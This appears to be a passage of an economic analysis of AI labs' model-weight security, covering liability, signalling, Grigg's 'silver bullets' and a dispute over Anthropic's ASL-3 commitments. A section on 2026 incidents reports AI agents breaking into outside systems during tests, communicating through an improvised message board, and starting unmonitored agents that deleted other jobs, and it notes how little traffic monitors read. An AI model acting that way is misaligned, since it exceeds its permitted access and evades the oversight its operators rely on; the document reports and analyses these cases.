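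The remedy in the first column is a trustworthy way for outsiders to check the lab, but in the second, someone also has to pay the lab, compel it, or make it liable for harm to others. If a government paid the missing $0.3 billion, the lab's total would reach $1.0 billion, just enough to cover the cost.

Liability could work even when customers cannot observe a lab's security, but only if enough thefts become known. Suppose a lab had to compensate others in full for any theft that became known. If 5% of thefts became known, its expected liability would be $0.15 billion, and better security would still be worth only $0.55 billion to it. At 25%, the figures would be $0.75 billion and $1.15 billion, and the lab would invest. The break-even rate in this example is 20%. This assumes that courts could establish the lab's fault and that the lab could afford to pay, both of which are doubtful for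 a theft by a state.

### Do buyers pay for security they can see?

Some evidence on this comes from household devices that connect to the internet. *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, by Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, reports an online study that gave its 180 participants a reason to reveal what they would really pay. Participants saw labels describing five security and privacy factors, such as access control, one at a time or together.

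Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023) describes a study in which participants chose between coupons, such as $15 off a smart speaker with automatic security updates or $35 off one without them. Anyone who took the smaller coupon valued the updates at $20 or more. Participants were willing to pay up to 50% more for devices with reassuring labels than for unlabeled ones.

So at least some people pay for security once they can see it, as the first column of the table requires. But 50% is the top of the range, and these buyers were protecting their own homes and data. Someone who buys an AI service benefits much less from the security of the model's weights, since most of the harm from a theft is likely to fall on other people. The customer resembles Varian's computer user, who would spend $100 on self-protection but not $1 on protecting Amazon.

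Some customers could themselves be harmed by a theft. A thief with a copy of the weights could take its time searching for inputs that make the model misbehave, then use them against a bank that relies on it. A defence ministry would care more than most customers about which foreign intelligence services had the model. But the smart-speaker result probably overstates what an ordinary business would pay for better security, and a small premium would put the lab in the second column.

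Labels also work best for qualities that are easy to state. *Security Update Labels* (2019) proposes telling buyers how long a manufacturer guarantees security updates and how quickly it will fix a flaw after learning of it, for instance within 30 days. Buyers can easily compare both, as they can the ratings on an energy label, and can notice if the updates stop early. They could also compare labels such as "SL4", but couldn't easily check whether those labels were accurate.

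### Economists who doubt that the market fails

Some economists reject the view that markets provide too little computer security. Those in the market-process school, which grew out of Austrian economics, judge a market by how quickly it corrects mistakes. They consider a successful attack weak evidence of market failure, because perfect security is impossible and customers may reasonably prefer a cheaper or faster product. They also argue that if customers want better security than they are getting, someone can make money by supplying it.

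Microsoft is one of their examples. Researchers published flaws in its software, customers complained, and in the early 2000s the company made security a priority and began to release fixes on a monthly schedule. Another example is payment cards, where the card companies set their own security standards for everyone who handles card data, because fraud would put people off using cards.

Both markets improved, which weighs against any claim that hidden quality must always produce bad security. But in both, the failures came to light. Researchers could examine a copy of Windows on their own computers and publish what they found, and cardholders could see fraudulent payments on their statements. A secret theft by a state generates no complaints, so the process that improved Windows would have far fewer known failures to correct.

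*Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* (Dourado, 2012) focuses on externalities. Dourado defines a market failure as a trade that would benefit someone and harm nobody, yet doesn't take place. He argues that an externality alone doesn't meet this definition, because the people affected can often strike a deal. For example, the economist Steven Cheung found that apple farmers routinely paid beekeepers for pollination. Economists had long cited this case as a market failure, because bees pollinate orchards and orchards feed bees, and it seemed that nobody paid for either.

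The people whom a stolen model might harm are too numerous and scattered to bargain with a lab, and most don't know they are at risk. A government could bargain for them by paying for stronger defences, but hidden quality would then become a problem again. In another of Dourado's examples, a farmer whose crops are being trampled by a neighbour's cattle can pay the neighbour to build a fence. The farmer can see whether the fence is there, whereas a government that pays a lab to move to SL4 has to find out whether the lab has really done so. So even where an externality is the main cause of weak security, the attempt to correct it may fail because outsiders can't check the result.

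Dourado also considers the worry that firms will neglect security because customers can't observe it. He replies that a firm can promise in its terms of service to notify customers of breaches, that courts can enforce the promise, and that firms fear for their reputations. After a breach of its PlayStation Network in 2011, Sony offered every user $1 million of identity-theft insurance. Dourado's reply is fair for breaches that firms discover, but it doesn't address thefts they miss.

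### How much of the loss the lab bears

The objection most relevant to the worked example is that firms have strong reasons of their own to prevent attacks. Dourado argues that this can make an externality irrelevant, and uses schooling as a stylised example. Suppose that society benefits when people can read, that pupils learn to read by the sixth grade, and that nobody drops out before the ninth. A subsidy for further schooling would not add to that benefit, because everyone already stays long enough to learn to read. Similarly, if a firm's own interests lead it to adopt every precaution that would also protect others, a government has nothing left to correct.

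This works well for defence against criminals. A lab has good commercial reasons to keep its model away from extortionists, and doing so also protects the public from whatever criminals might do with the model.

Dourado's argument works less well for defence against states. If a lab's own interests justify only SL3, others get none of the $3 billion benefit in the example. Dourado acknowledges that the argument can fail when a choice comes in large steps, and defence against states is somewhat like this. A lab can adopt measures one at a time, but a state will look for whichever weakness remains, so half of the upgrade may deliver much less than half of the protection.

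How much a lab would lose also depends on what the thief does with the model. If a state passed the weights to a company that sold a cheaper copy, the lab would lose customers, possibly without learning why. If an intelligence service kept the model for its own cyberattacks, the lab might lose almost nothing while the victims lost a great deal. The lab therefore has the least incentive to guard against a thief who keeps the theft secret and uses the model to harm others.

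A lab's managers may care about those people. Suppose that in the worked example they gave harm to others a fifth of the weight they gave the lab's own losses. They would count $0.6 billion of the $3 billion, which added to the lab's own $0.4 billion makes $1 billion, just enough to cover the cost. A lab whose leaders believe their model is dangerous might therefore invest in security even if nobody else could see it or would pay for it. Outsiders would have trouble telling that lab from one whose leaders only claimed to believe this.

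Dourado's factual challenge is harder to answer. He cites a 2004 survey in which 63% of financial firms reported a larger security budget than the year before. He also cites an estimate from 2000 that firms invested too much in security, because it brought them lower returns than other technology did. He asks which worthwhile precautions firms are failing to take that governments should require. Ignorance of what works may hold firms back more than a lack of incentive does.

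The surveys are old and don't cover AI labs, and a growing budget can still be too small. British banks spent more than American ones and still suffered more fraud. RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 name specific precautions, such as hardware that limits how fast data can leave. But the list doesn't show whether these precautions are worth their cost, which is Dourado's question.

He also argues that some relatively unsafe cars belong on the road because their buyers prefer to spend the money on something else. By the same reasoning, SL3 might be the right level for some labs. In the worked example, it would be the right level if a theft threatened others with less than $0.6 billion of harm, because the total benefit would then be less than the $1.0 billion cost. However, the buyer of an unsafe car bears much of the danger, while most of the people a stolen model might harm have no say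 in the lab's choice. The case for stronger defences therefore depends heavily on the $3 billion, and any real figure for the harm a stolen model would do would be largely guesswork.

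## When the lab does not know how secure it is

A lab can know exactly which controls it has installed without knowing whether they would stop an attack by a state, or whether such an attack has already succeeded. In the examples so far, a lab was assumed to know whether it is at SL3 or SL4, while only outsiders had to guess, just as the owner of a lemon in Akerlof's market knows that it is a lemon.

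### The market for silver bullets

In *The Market for Silver Bullets*, Grigg (2008) argued that security isn't a market for lemons. Buyers of security products know too little to choose well, and sellers may not know enough either.

His main example is a burglar alarm. The owner can check that it beeps, but not that it reduces burglaries. Pretending to be a burglar doesn't help much, because the owner doesn't know what a burglar knows. A hired burglar might be incompetent or dishonest, and would find only some of the gaps. The manufacturer has the same problem, because real burglars don't take part in its tests, and they look for whatever the tests missed.

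Grigg sorted markets by who knows the quality of the good, in a table that first appeared in Financial Cryptography's *Markets in Imperfect Information* (2006):

| | Buyer knows | Buyer does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller knows** | Efficient goods | Lemons (used cars) |
| **Seller does not know** | "Limes" (insurance) | Silver bullets (security) |

In insurance, the buyer knows more about the risk than the insurer does, which is the reverse of the used-car market, where the seller knows more. In the software business, a "silver bullet" is a product that people promote as a cure without good reason to think it works.

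Labs struggle to decide how much to spend on security because they don't know how likely an attack is or what a security measure would achieve, and the attacker is working to change both. If they knew both, the calculation would be simple. Suppose an attack would cost *C* and has a probability *p*. A measure that cuts the cost by a share *S* and the probability by a share *s* is worth *Cp*(*S* + *s* − *sS*). If an attack would cost $100 million and has a 10% chance of happening in a year, halving the chance is worth $5 million a year, and halving both the chance and the damage is worth $7.5 million.

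An AI lab can test its defences by paying professionals to attack its systems. But a hired team working for a few weeks within the law is a poor substitute for a state's top-priority operation. The lab therefore learns more from such tests about how it would fare against criminals than against states.

### Why firms copy one another

If nobody can tell which security measures work, Grigg argues, firms choose the ones that will protect them from blame. A breach has direct costs, such as stolen money, but the bad publicity can cost more. The publicity spreads to competitors, who try to reassure their customers by pointing to something they do that the victim didn't. A firm can protect itself by adopting the same measures as everyone else, and the industry comes to call the shared set "best practice".

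An example with invented figures shows how a poor security measure can stay in use. Suppose every firm in an industry has a 10% chance of a breach each year and only enough staff to run one security measure. Measures A and B each cost $2 million a year. A cuts the chance of a breach to 9%, and B cuts it to 5%. A breach costs a firm $100 million, plus $200 million in lost business if the firm wasn't using the measure its rivals use. The table gives a firm's expected cost per year.

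| | Rivals use A | Rivals use B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses A** | $11 million | $29 million |
| **Firm uses B** | $17 million | $7 million |

When everyone uses A, a firm that switches to B alone becomes safer, but its expected cost rises from $11 million to $17 million. So no firm switches, although all the firms would save $4 million a year if they switched together. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no one gains by changing course alone. An industry where everyone uses B is just as stable, and whether an industry ends up with A or B may depend on what a few firms happened to buy early on.

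The result depends on outsiders not knowing that B works better. If customers could see that it does, they would have no reason to punish a firm for choosing it. In this example, a firm would switch alone if the extra loss were below $80 million.

Grigg thought firms would resist improvements for the same reason. When one firm introduces a new measure, its rivals have to either pay for it too or ridicule it, which costs less. Meanwhile, attackers adapt. In late 2004, American banking regulators began to insist on two-factor security, which asks customers for a second proof of identity besides a password. Within a year, before the banks had agreed on what to do, attackers were bypassing it by working from inside the customer's web browser.

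AI labs have similar reasons to imitate one another. A lab that lost its weights would want to show that it had the same controls as its competitors, and a shared list such as RAND's would make this easier. But the labs haven't converged as Grigg's model predicts, since only some have made public commitments on security. RAND also based its list on a study of possible attacks, which is a better way to choose controls than by chance, as happens in Grigg's model.

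### Firms that rate themselves alike

Grigg found some support in a survey that Microsoft and the security company RSA had commissioned from the research company Forrester. Financial Cryptography quotes its main finding, that nearly all the companies rated their security controls equally effective, even though the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. Companies with many incidents were still likely to call their programmes "very effective". Forrester concluded that most companies didn't know whether their data security worked.

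The companies in the survey had bought their defences, so Grigg counted the result as evidence about buyers. He admitted that he had only anecdotes that sellers were equally ignorant. He suggested testing this by asking suppliers and customers similar questions and checking whether the suppliers' claims matched the customers' incidents.

The survey is more relevant to AI labs than this suggests, because the surveyed companies were in the position of a lab rather than of its customers. A lab buys or builds its defences and then sells a service that depends on them. The companies knew about their own incidents but still seem to have learned little from them about their controls.

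The result may have another explanation. Forrester also found that firms with more valuable information had more incidents, so two firms with equally good controls might have different records because more people attack one of them. The survey is also sixteen years old. Even so, it suggests that a company's confidence in its own security is weak evidence of how secure it is, particularly against attackers who go undetected.

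### What AI labs failed to notice

Several failures that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 show how long a leading lab can miss a problem in its own systems.

| Failure | When it began | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for contractors | May 2025 | Not reported | Eleven months |
| Contractors used Anthropic models without permission | Spring 2026 | An outsider | Several weeks |
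| Claude models broke into real systems during tests | April 2026 | Anthropic, after a similar disclosure by OpenAI | About three months |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Up to five days for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI |

In a Risk Report on August 14, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters, which block exchanges that could help someone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of suspicious exchanges, so reviewers had nothing to alert them.

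However, Anthropic had kept the transcripts and used a Claude model to search them. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

An outside tip revealed the unauthorised access in April 2026. Contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained an API key, a credential that lets software send questions to a model. The route had been open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but had noticed nothing in the preceding weeks. Anthropic states that nobody took any weights, which is easy to believe because an API key lets someone use a model without giving them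 the file.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in the same month that members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. This may be the same case, although SiliconANGLE describes access through a contractor's borrowed credentials rather than a platform flaw.

The break-ins during tests are a different kind of failure, because Anthropic had the evidence and hadn't looked at it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfigured test environment had given Anthropic's models access to the internet. A letter from the office of U.S. Rep. Casar points out that Anthropic began to review its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. Casar saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Once staff started looking, they found and reported three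 incidents within a week.

Those three break-ins were easy to miss. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) says the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, or about 47,000 times for every break-in. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security parts of the report, adds that Anthropic's automated monitors read only 0.2% of this type of traffic. If the monitors chose exchanges at random, they would have had an 18% chance of reading at least one exchange from an incident that took 100.

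The same commentary describes an incident that staff noticed only because of the damage. An employee gave an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other, unmonitored agents, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no record of what the agent did.

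### Who discovered the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion the company had detected earlier that week. The disclosure attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible.

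OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer that wanted to know whether the attack had affected its own data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) dates this contact to July 16. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity inside the company's own systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the discovery of the link with Hugging Face to July 20. Willison adds that OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

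OpenAI (2026) wrote in its July 21 announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is accurate for OpenAI's own systems, but Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in to its systems five days earlier.

OpenAI also had an earlier warning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent communicating through an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or what the messages meant. So some of the information OpenAI needed was already inside the company about eight weeks before it understood what had happened.

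### How far this applies to theft by a state

The eleven-month gap is a poor estimate of how long a theft of weights would take to discover. None of the failures above involved a spy copying weights, which a lab guards more closely than its contractors' conversations. Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, and central monitoring for unusual activity. A very large outgoing file should also be easier to spot than one bad conversation among 133 million.

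On the other hand, a state's spies would be harder to detect than a configuration error because they try to hide. The labs learned of their failures from an outsider's tip, a rival's announcement, a break-in that another company noticed, and missing jobs. A secret theft would probably produce none of these, so the lab would have to rely mostly on its own monitoring.

OpenAI's monitoring did raise the alarm on July 19, six days after the agents had turned back to the company's internal networks. A lab that takes this long to notice an intruder can still protect its weights if it limits how fast they can be copied. In six days, an intruder could easily copy the whole two-terabyte file from the earlier example over a fast connection, but only about 3% of it if the lab had capped the speed at a megabit per second.

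The cases are also a biased sample because they include only failures that somebody eventually found. A theft that a lab never discovers would not appear in the table.

### The lab still knows more than its customers

An AI lab knows more about its own security than outsiders do, although Grigg's table treats the seller of security as no better informed than the buyer. The lab has logs, the results of its own tests, and staff who know which rules people ignore. Anthropic left some of this knowledge out of the published version of its August report. It removed its caveats on six of the ten controls that protect its weights, without identifying the six, and described certain weaknesses in its monitoring only in the unredacted version. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had found several more during three weeks of test attacks.

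Anthropic also gave one of its Claude models access to internal documents and messages and asked it to check the draft report for omissions. The model's review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had removed an entire incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave. The model is Anthropic's own product, so it is not an independent reviewer, but Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

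A lab may also know that its defences are too weak without knowing whether anyone has exploited them. Anthropic acknowledges that no frontier developer, including itself, is secure against states with previously unknown methods of attack.

The information asymmetry therefore remains, but it does not fully fit Akerlof's model, in which the seller knows the quality of the goods. The lab knows which controls it has and some of their faults, and it keeps much of this from outsiders. Neither side knows about the thefts and faults that the lab has missed.

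### What honest disclosure leaves out

A lab can mislead its readers without hiding anything. In February 2026 Anthropic published its first Risk Report, which rated the relevant risk from its models as very low. The report discussed Anthropic's real-time filters, but the company had not considered its contractors' platforms, where the filters had been off since the previous May. In August it corrected the February rating to low. Outsiders could not have found the mistake by reading the first report carefully, because Anthropic hadn't found it either.

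The same limit applies when a lab announces that it has looked for a problem and found nothing. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) states that the company found no malicious activity on its Fable and Mythos models. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the search was to find such activity if it existed.

An earlier example started from a 30% chance that a state had stolen a lab's weights, and public silence lowered that only to about 29%. Suppose the lab now searches its records and honestly reports no sign of theft.

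| Chance that the search would have found a theft | Estimate after the lab reports none |
|---|---|
| 20% | 26% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 90% | 4% |

The lab's report is more informative than silence in every row, so outsiders have good reason to want it. But the lab has to guess which row it is in. It can stage thefts and count how many its monitors catch, though this only measures how well they detect the methods its testers thought of.

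Misplaced confidence also affects how much a lab invests. Suppose the lab in the first section's example is at SL3 but sincerely believes that it is already at SL4. It tells its customers so, collects the extra $150 million a year and sees no reason to spend $200 million on the upgrade. The outcome is the same as if it had lied, but a penalty for lying would not deter it. (A lab that underestimated its security would make the opposite mistake and might overspend, but the Forrester survey suggests that overconfidence is more common.)

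However, one lab's disclosure can help another discover its own failures. Anthropic reviewed its tests because OpenAI had published what went wrong in its own, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. Grigg recommended this kind of sharing but expected little of it, since the firm that shares bears the cost while its rivals get much of the benefit. He thought better information would turn the market for silver bullets into a market for lemons. Labs would then know more about their own weaknesses, but outsiders would depend on the labs to report them.

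## Claims of security and what makes them believable

A lab's statement about its own security informs outsiders only if a badly protected lab would have been less likely to make it. Any lab can write that it takes security seriously, so readers learn nothing from that sentence. The argument's third premise is that contracts and investment follow claims of security. The damage this does depends on what labs claim and what they risk by making false claims.

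### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. A listener can still learn from cheap talk when the speaker wants the same thing as the listener. Two friends arranging to meet have no reason to lie about where they will be, but a lab that wants a contract has an incentive to overstate its security.

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows how actions can be informative where words are not. In its example, employers can't tell which applicants are productive, but they can see how much education each one has. Some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, because the more productive ones find studying easier.

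Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A productive applicant spends 0.75 on education to earn an extra 1, which is worthwhile. A less productive applicant would have to spend 1.5 for the same raise, so they get no education. Employers therefore guess correctly that educated applicants are more productive, even though education teaches nobody anything in this model. Any requirement between one and two units would sort the applicants equally well.

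Education here is a costly signal, an act that shows quality because a low-quality party would not gain by imitating it. The table applies the idea to two labs, with an invented reward of 100 for any lab that outsiders think is secure.

| What the lab does to win the reward | Secure lab | Insecure lab | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An act that costs a secure lab 50 and an insecure one 150 | Gains 50 | Loses 50 | Only the secure lab |
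| A statement that costs either lab 1 | Gains 99 | Gains 99 | Both |
| An advertising campaign that costs either lab 150 | Loses 50 | Loses 50 | Neither |

A signal separates the two labs only if the reward is larger than the secure lab's cost of sending it and smaller than the insecure lab's. The advertising campaign shows that expense alone isn't enough. A signal can also stop working when the reward grows. If the reward rose to 200, the insecure lab would gain 50 by paying the 150, and outsiders could no longer tell the two labs apart. As AI contracts grow, insecure labs may find it worthwhile to imitate signals that only secure labs used to send.

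Nelson argued that heavy spending on advertising is itself evidence of an experience good's quality, because only a maker whose customers come back can recover the cost. The argument fails for the security of weights, since a lab's customers stay or leave for other reasons.

Real signals usually only partly separate secure labs from insecure ones. Suppose half of all labs are secure, and that 90% of the secure labs take some action but only 30% of the insecure ones do. A lab that takes the action then has a 75% chance of being secure. If every lab makes a certain statement, a lab that makes it still has a 50% chance of being secure.

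A lab's claim about its security is more believable when the lab risks a penalty for lying. If outsiders expose a false claim with probability *q*, and the lab loses *F* when exposed, the expected penalty for lying is *qF*. If the lab would gain 100 from the lie, it is better off not lying once *qF* exceeds 100. The penalty must therefore exceed 125 if outsiders expose 80% of false claims, or 2,000 if they expose 5%.

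### Reputation when lies rarely come out

The penalty for a false claim is normally a loss of reputation. A restaurant that advertises fresh fish but serves frozen will lose the customers who notice, and their future spending. It stays honest if that spending is worth more to it than the money saved by using frozen fish.

The earlier example of a lab choosing between SL3 and SL4 shows how this depends on exposure. If the lab really moves to SL4, it gains $30 million a year after costs. If it stays at SL3 and lies, it gains $150 million a year until customers learn the truth, and nothing after that. The table gives the present value of both choices at a discount rate of 10%, so $110 next year is worth $100 now.

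| Chance each year that customers learn the truth | Value of lying | Value of really moving to SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,100 million | $330 million |
| 20% | $550 million | $330 million |
| 40% | $330 million | $330 million |
| 60% | $236 million | $330 million |

If an exposed lab loses only its premium, honesty about security is more profitable than lying only when customers have a better than 40% chance of discovering the lie each year. But the lab might also lose ordinary business, staff and the trust of governments. With a 5% chance of exposure, lying would stop being profitable if the scandal cost the lab about $2.3 billion on top of the lost premium. That is half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, a large but not absurd estimate of what a proven lie about security could cost a leading lab.

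But the chance of exposure could easily be below 5%. A state has to steal the weights, the theft has to become known, and the evidence has to show that the lab's claim was false rather than that the attacker was exceptionally good. If a theft has a 20% chance of happening in a year, a 25% chance of becoming known and a 50% chance of discrediting the claim, customers have a 2.5% chance of learning that year that the claim was false.

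Some false claims can be exposed without a theft. If a lab states that two people must approve every request for access to the weights, hundreds of employees may know whether this is true, and one of them can tell a journalist. No employee knows as well whether the defences as a whole would stop a state. So concern for reputation does more to keep labs honest about which controls they have than about how well those controls work.

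### What the labs claim

Google's claim that its security for the Gemini 2.5 models was "aligned with" SL2 is believable partly because it is modest. A company willing to lie would probably have claimed a higher level. But "aligned with" could mean either that Google had adopted the controls RAND lists for SL2 or that it had tested whether those controls would stop the attackers SL2 is designed for.

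Anthropic uses its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set requirements for model security and safeguards against misuse. ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards, though they cover similar attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires the company, under ASL-3, to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers attackers including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and states running broad, untargeted campaigns. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

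In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic announced that it had adopted ASL-3. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new controls behind the claim. For instance, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The company also described its limits on outgoing data as preliminary, listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its future tasks, and said it had not achieved total assurance.

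In the document, Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees were in "security and security-adjacent roles". An outsider would need a staff list and a definition of "security-adjacent" to confirm that number. The definition matters because Anthropic had expected to need 5 to 10% of its employees in security, and reclassifying three of every 1,000 employees would put it below that range.

Anthropic also judges for itself whether it meets the standard. Under the policy, the chief executive and an officer responsible for it make the final decision. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were good.

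Other labs have committed to less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The table shows its findings on weight security at five leading labs.

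| Lab | What its policy contained | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | RAND security levels, matched to how capable a model is | 75% for stating a target, 50% for a measurable one |
| Meta | Access limited to a small number of experts for the most dangerous models | 75% for stating a target, 10% for describing measures |
| OpenAI | Detailed measures for models at its "High" level of capability but not at "Critical"; no statement of how much security is enough | 10% for stating a target, 40% for describing measures |
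| Anthropic | Detailed measures for ASL-2, broad aims for ASL-3 | 40% for describing measures |
| xAI | A sentence about having "appropriate information security standards" | 0% for describing measures |

Only two of the twelve companies scored above zero for a measurable security target, including Google DeepMind, which scored because it cited RAND's levels. Evidence that the measures met the target was also scarce. Amazon scored 50% for using mathematical methods to verify some of its controls, while eight companies scored 10% or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described substantial outside verification, and each scored 25% for it.

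These scores measure what companies wrote, so a low score doesn't prove that a company's defences are poor. A lab with strong defences and a short policy would score badly, while one that made detailed promises and broke them would score well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits. As an example of a broken promise, they cite xAI's release of its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its policy called for.

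The scoring also rewards wording, although a security target is far easier to write than to meet. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, got the highest score for stating its security target, 90%, partly because its policy requires that even state-sponsored attackers be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, disclosed that it had helped write that policy.

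The policies in the study date mostly from 2025, and some have changed since, but Anthropic's position on state attackers has changed little. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, says that defending against the most capable of them requires "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". An admission like this is more credible than a boast, because a lab gains little by inventing it.

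The labs' modest claims are some evidence against the third premise. If customers would pay $150 million a year for a well-written claim to be at SL4, some lab should have made that claim by now. Google claimed SL2, Anthropic excludes targeted attacks by states from its claim, and OpenAI didn't name a sufficient level. Perhaps labs fear the consequences of a false claim more than the argument assumes, or perhaps customers would pay little for protection against states even if they believed it worked. Labs may still profit from seeming generally competent, which doesn't require a false statement.

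### The dispute over ASL-3

A public argument in late 2025 shows how hard it is to check even a fairly specific claim. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, accused Anthropic of probably breaking its own policy. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned as follows:

1. A lab's weights are no safer than the data centres that hold them.
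2. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and had not excluded those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. All three companies offer Claude to their own cloud customers in many regions, so their data centres must hold copies of the weights.
4. A senior executive at one of them could give a team of spies physical access to those machines, and could have the access logs altered.
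5. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights from a machine's memory.

Habryka didn't think such a theft was likely. He gave about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. He also didn't call Anthropic's use of these data centres especially reckless, but he wanted to find out whether the policy meant anything.

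Max Hodak, who argued with Habryka on Twitter, thought the scenario absurd because a company caught stealing from a customer would face criminal prosecution and lose far more than it could gain. Habryka replied that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests when it had less to gain. He added that Anthropic had promised protection against whole classes of attacker, whether or not they had much motive.

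Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied in the comments that Anthropic extended its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed its models, including cloud providers, and had made no exceptions. He added that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that a cloud provider could not extract the weights even if its executives wanted to. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the policy's latest version, which excluded "sophisticated insiders", addressed the concern, and made some further comments off the record.

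Clinton's public reply is better evidence than an anonymous assurance, because he signed it and would suffer if someone proved it false. But a company that had misjudged its cloud providers could have sent the same reply in good faith.

#### Who counts as an insider

The argument then shifted to the meaning of "insider". Anthropic's policy defined a sophisticated insider as one with standing access to the systems that handle the weights or the ability to request temporary access, but it didn't specify whether an insider had to work for Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, told Habryka that his scenario was outside the policy's scope. The participants ended up discussing three possible meanings of the word.

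| Who is a "sophisticated insider"? | Does the exclusion cover a cloud executive? |
|---|---|
| An Anthropic employee or contractor with access to the relevant systems; Habryka had expected 50 to 100 people | No, so Anthropic has to be able to stop them |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to the relevant systems; Habryka estimated 2,000 to 3,000 people | Yes |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights themselves, which is how Karnofsky had understood it | Only if the executive has that authorisation |

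Karnofsky found support for a broad reading of "insider" in US government cybersecurity guidance, which applies the word to people with authorised access. He also thought the broad reading made sense because anyone with legitimate access is hard to stop. One participant searched the RAND report and found that it nearly always discussed insiders as employees, though one phrase mentioned employees only as an example of insiders.

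Habryka said that everyone he had asked outside Anthropic, and Anthropic's own Claude, read the word as he did. He was 75% confident that a neutral judge would agree with him. Anthropic also put its definition of insiders in a footnote to the phrase "internal employees", which supports his reading.

Another commenter pointed out a problem with any broad exclusion. Criminals often break in by taking over an insider's account, so a lab that can't stop its insiders may also be unable to stop the criminals it does promise to stop.

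Karnofsky then conceded that he didn't know why Anthropic had worded the definition that way, even after asking around. He guessed that someone who could log in to the same machines but wasn't authorised to access the weights would find it quite difficult to steal them, though he said he was not personally confident of this. Habryka concluded that if cloud executives lacked authorised access, the exclusion didn't cover them, and the accusation stood.

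#### Why nobody outside could settle it

Even if everyone had agreed on what "insider" meant, outsiders would still have needed to know who at Amazon, Google and Microsoft had access to the weights, what protections Anthropic's contracts required, and whether those protections would withstand someone with physical control of the machines. Anthropic had published a little about the contracts. According to its ASL-3 report, cloud partners had to match its controls, including approval by several people, records of access and protection against their own insiders. The report included no test results.

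One commenter argued that Habryka had confused being near a server with having access to what was on it. The commenter pointed out that Amazon designs its Nitro servers so that none of its staff can get at customers' data. The security company NCC Group had examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim.

That is a serious objection to Habryka's scenario of executives walking up to the machines, but it concerned one provider's system. Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating its protections. He also cited an Anthropic paper on what data centres would need to do to withstand such attacks, and inferred that they weren't yet doing it. His inference is reasonable, but a company can recommend precautions that some of its suppliers already take.

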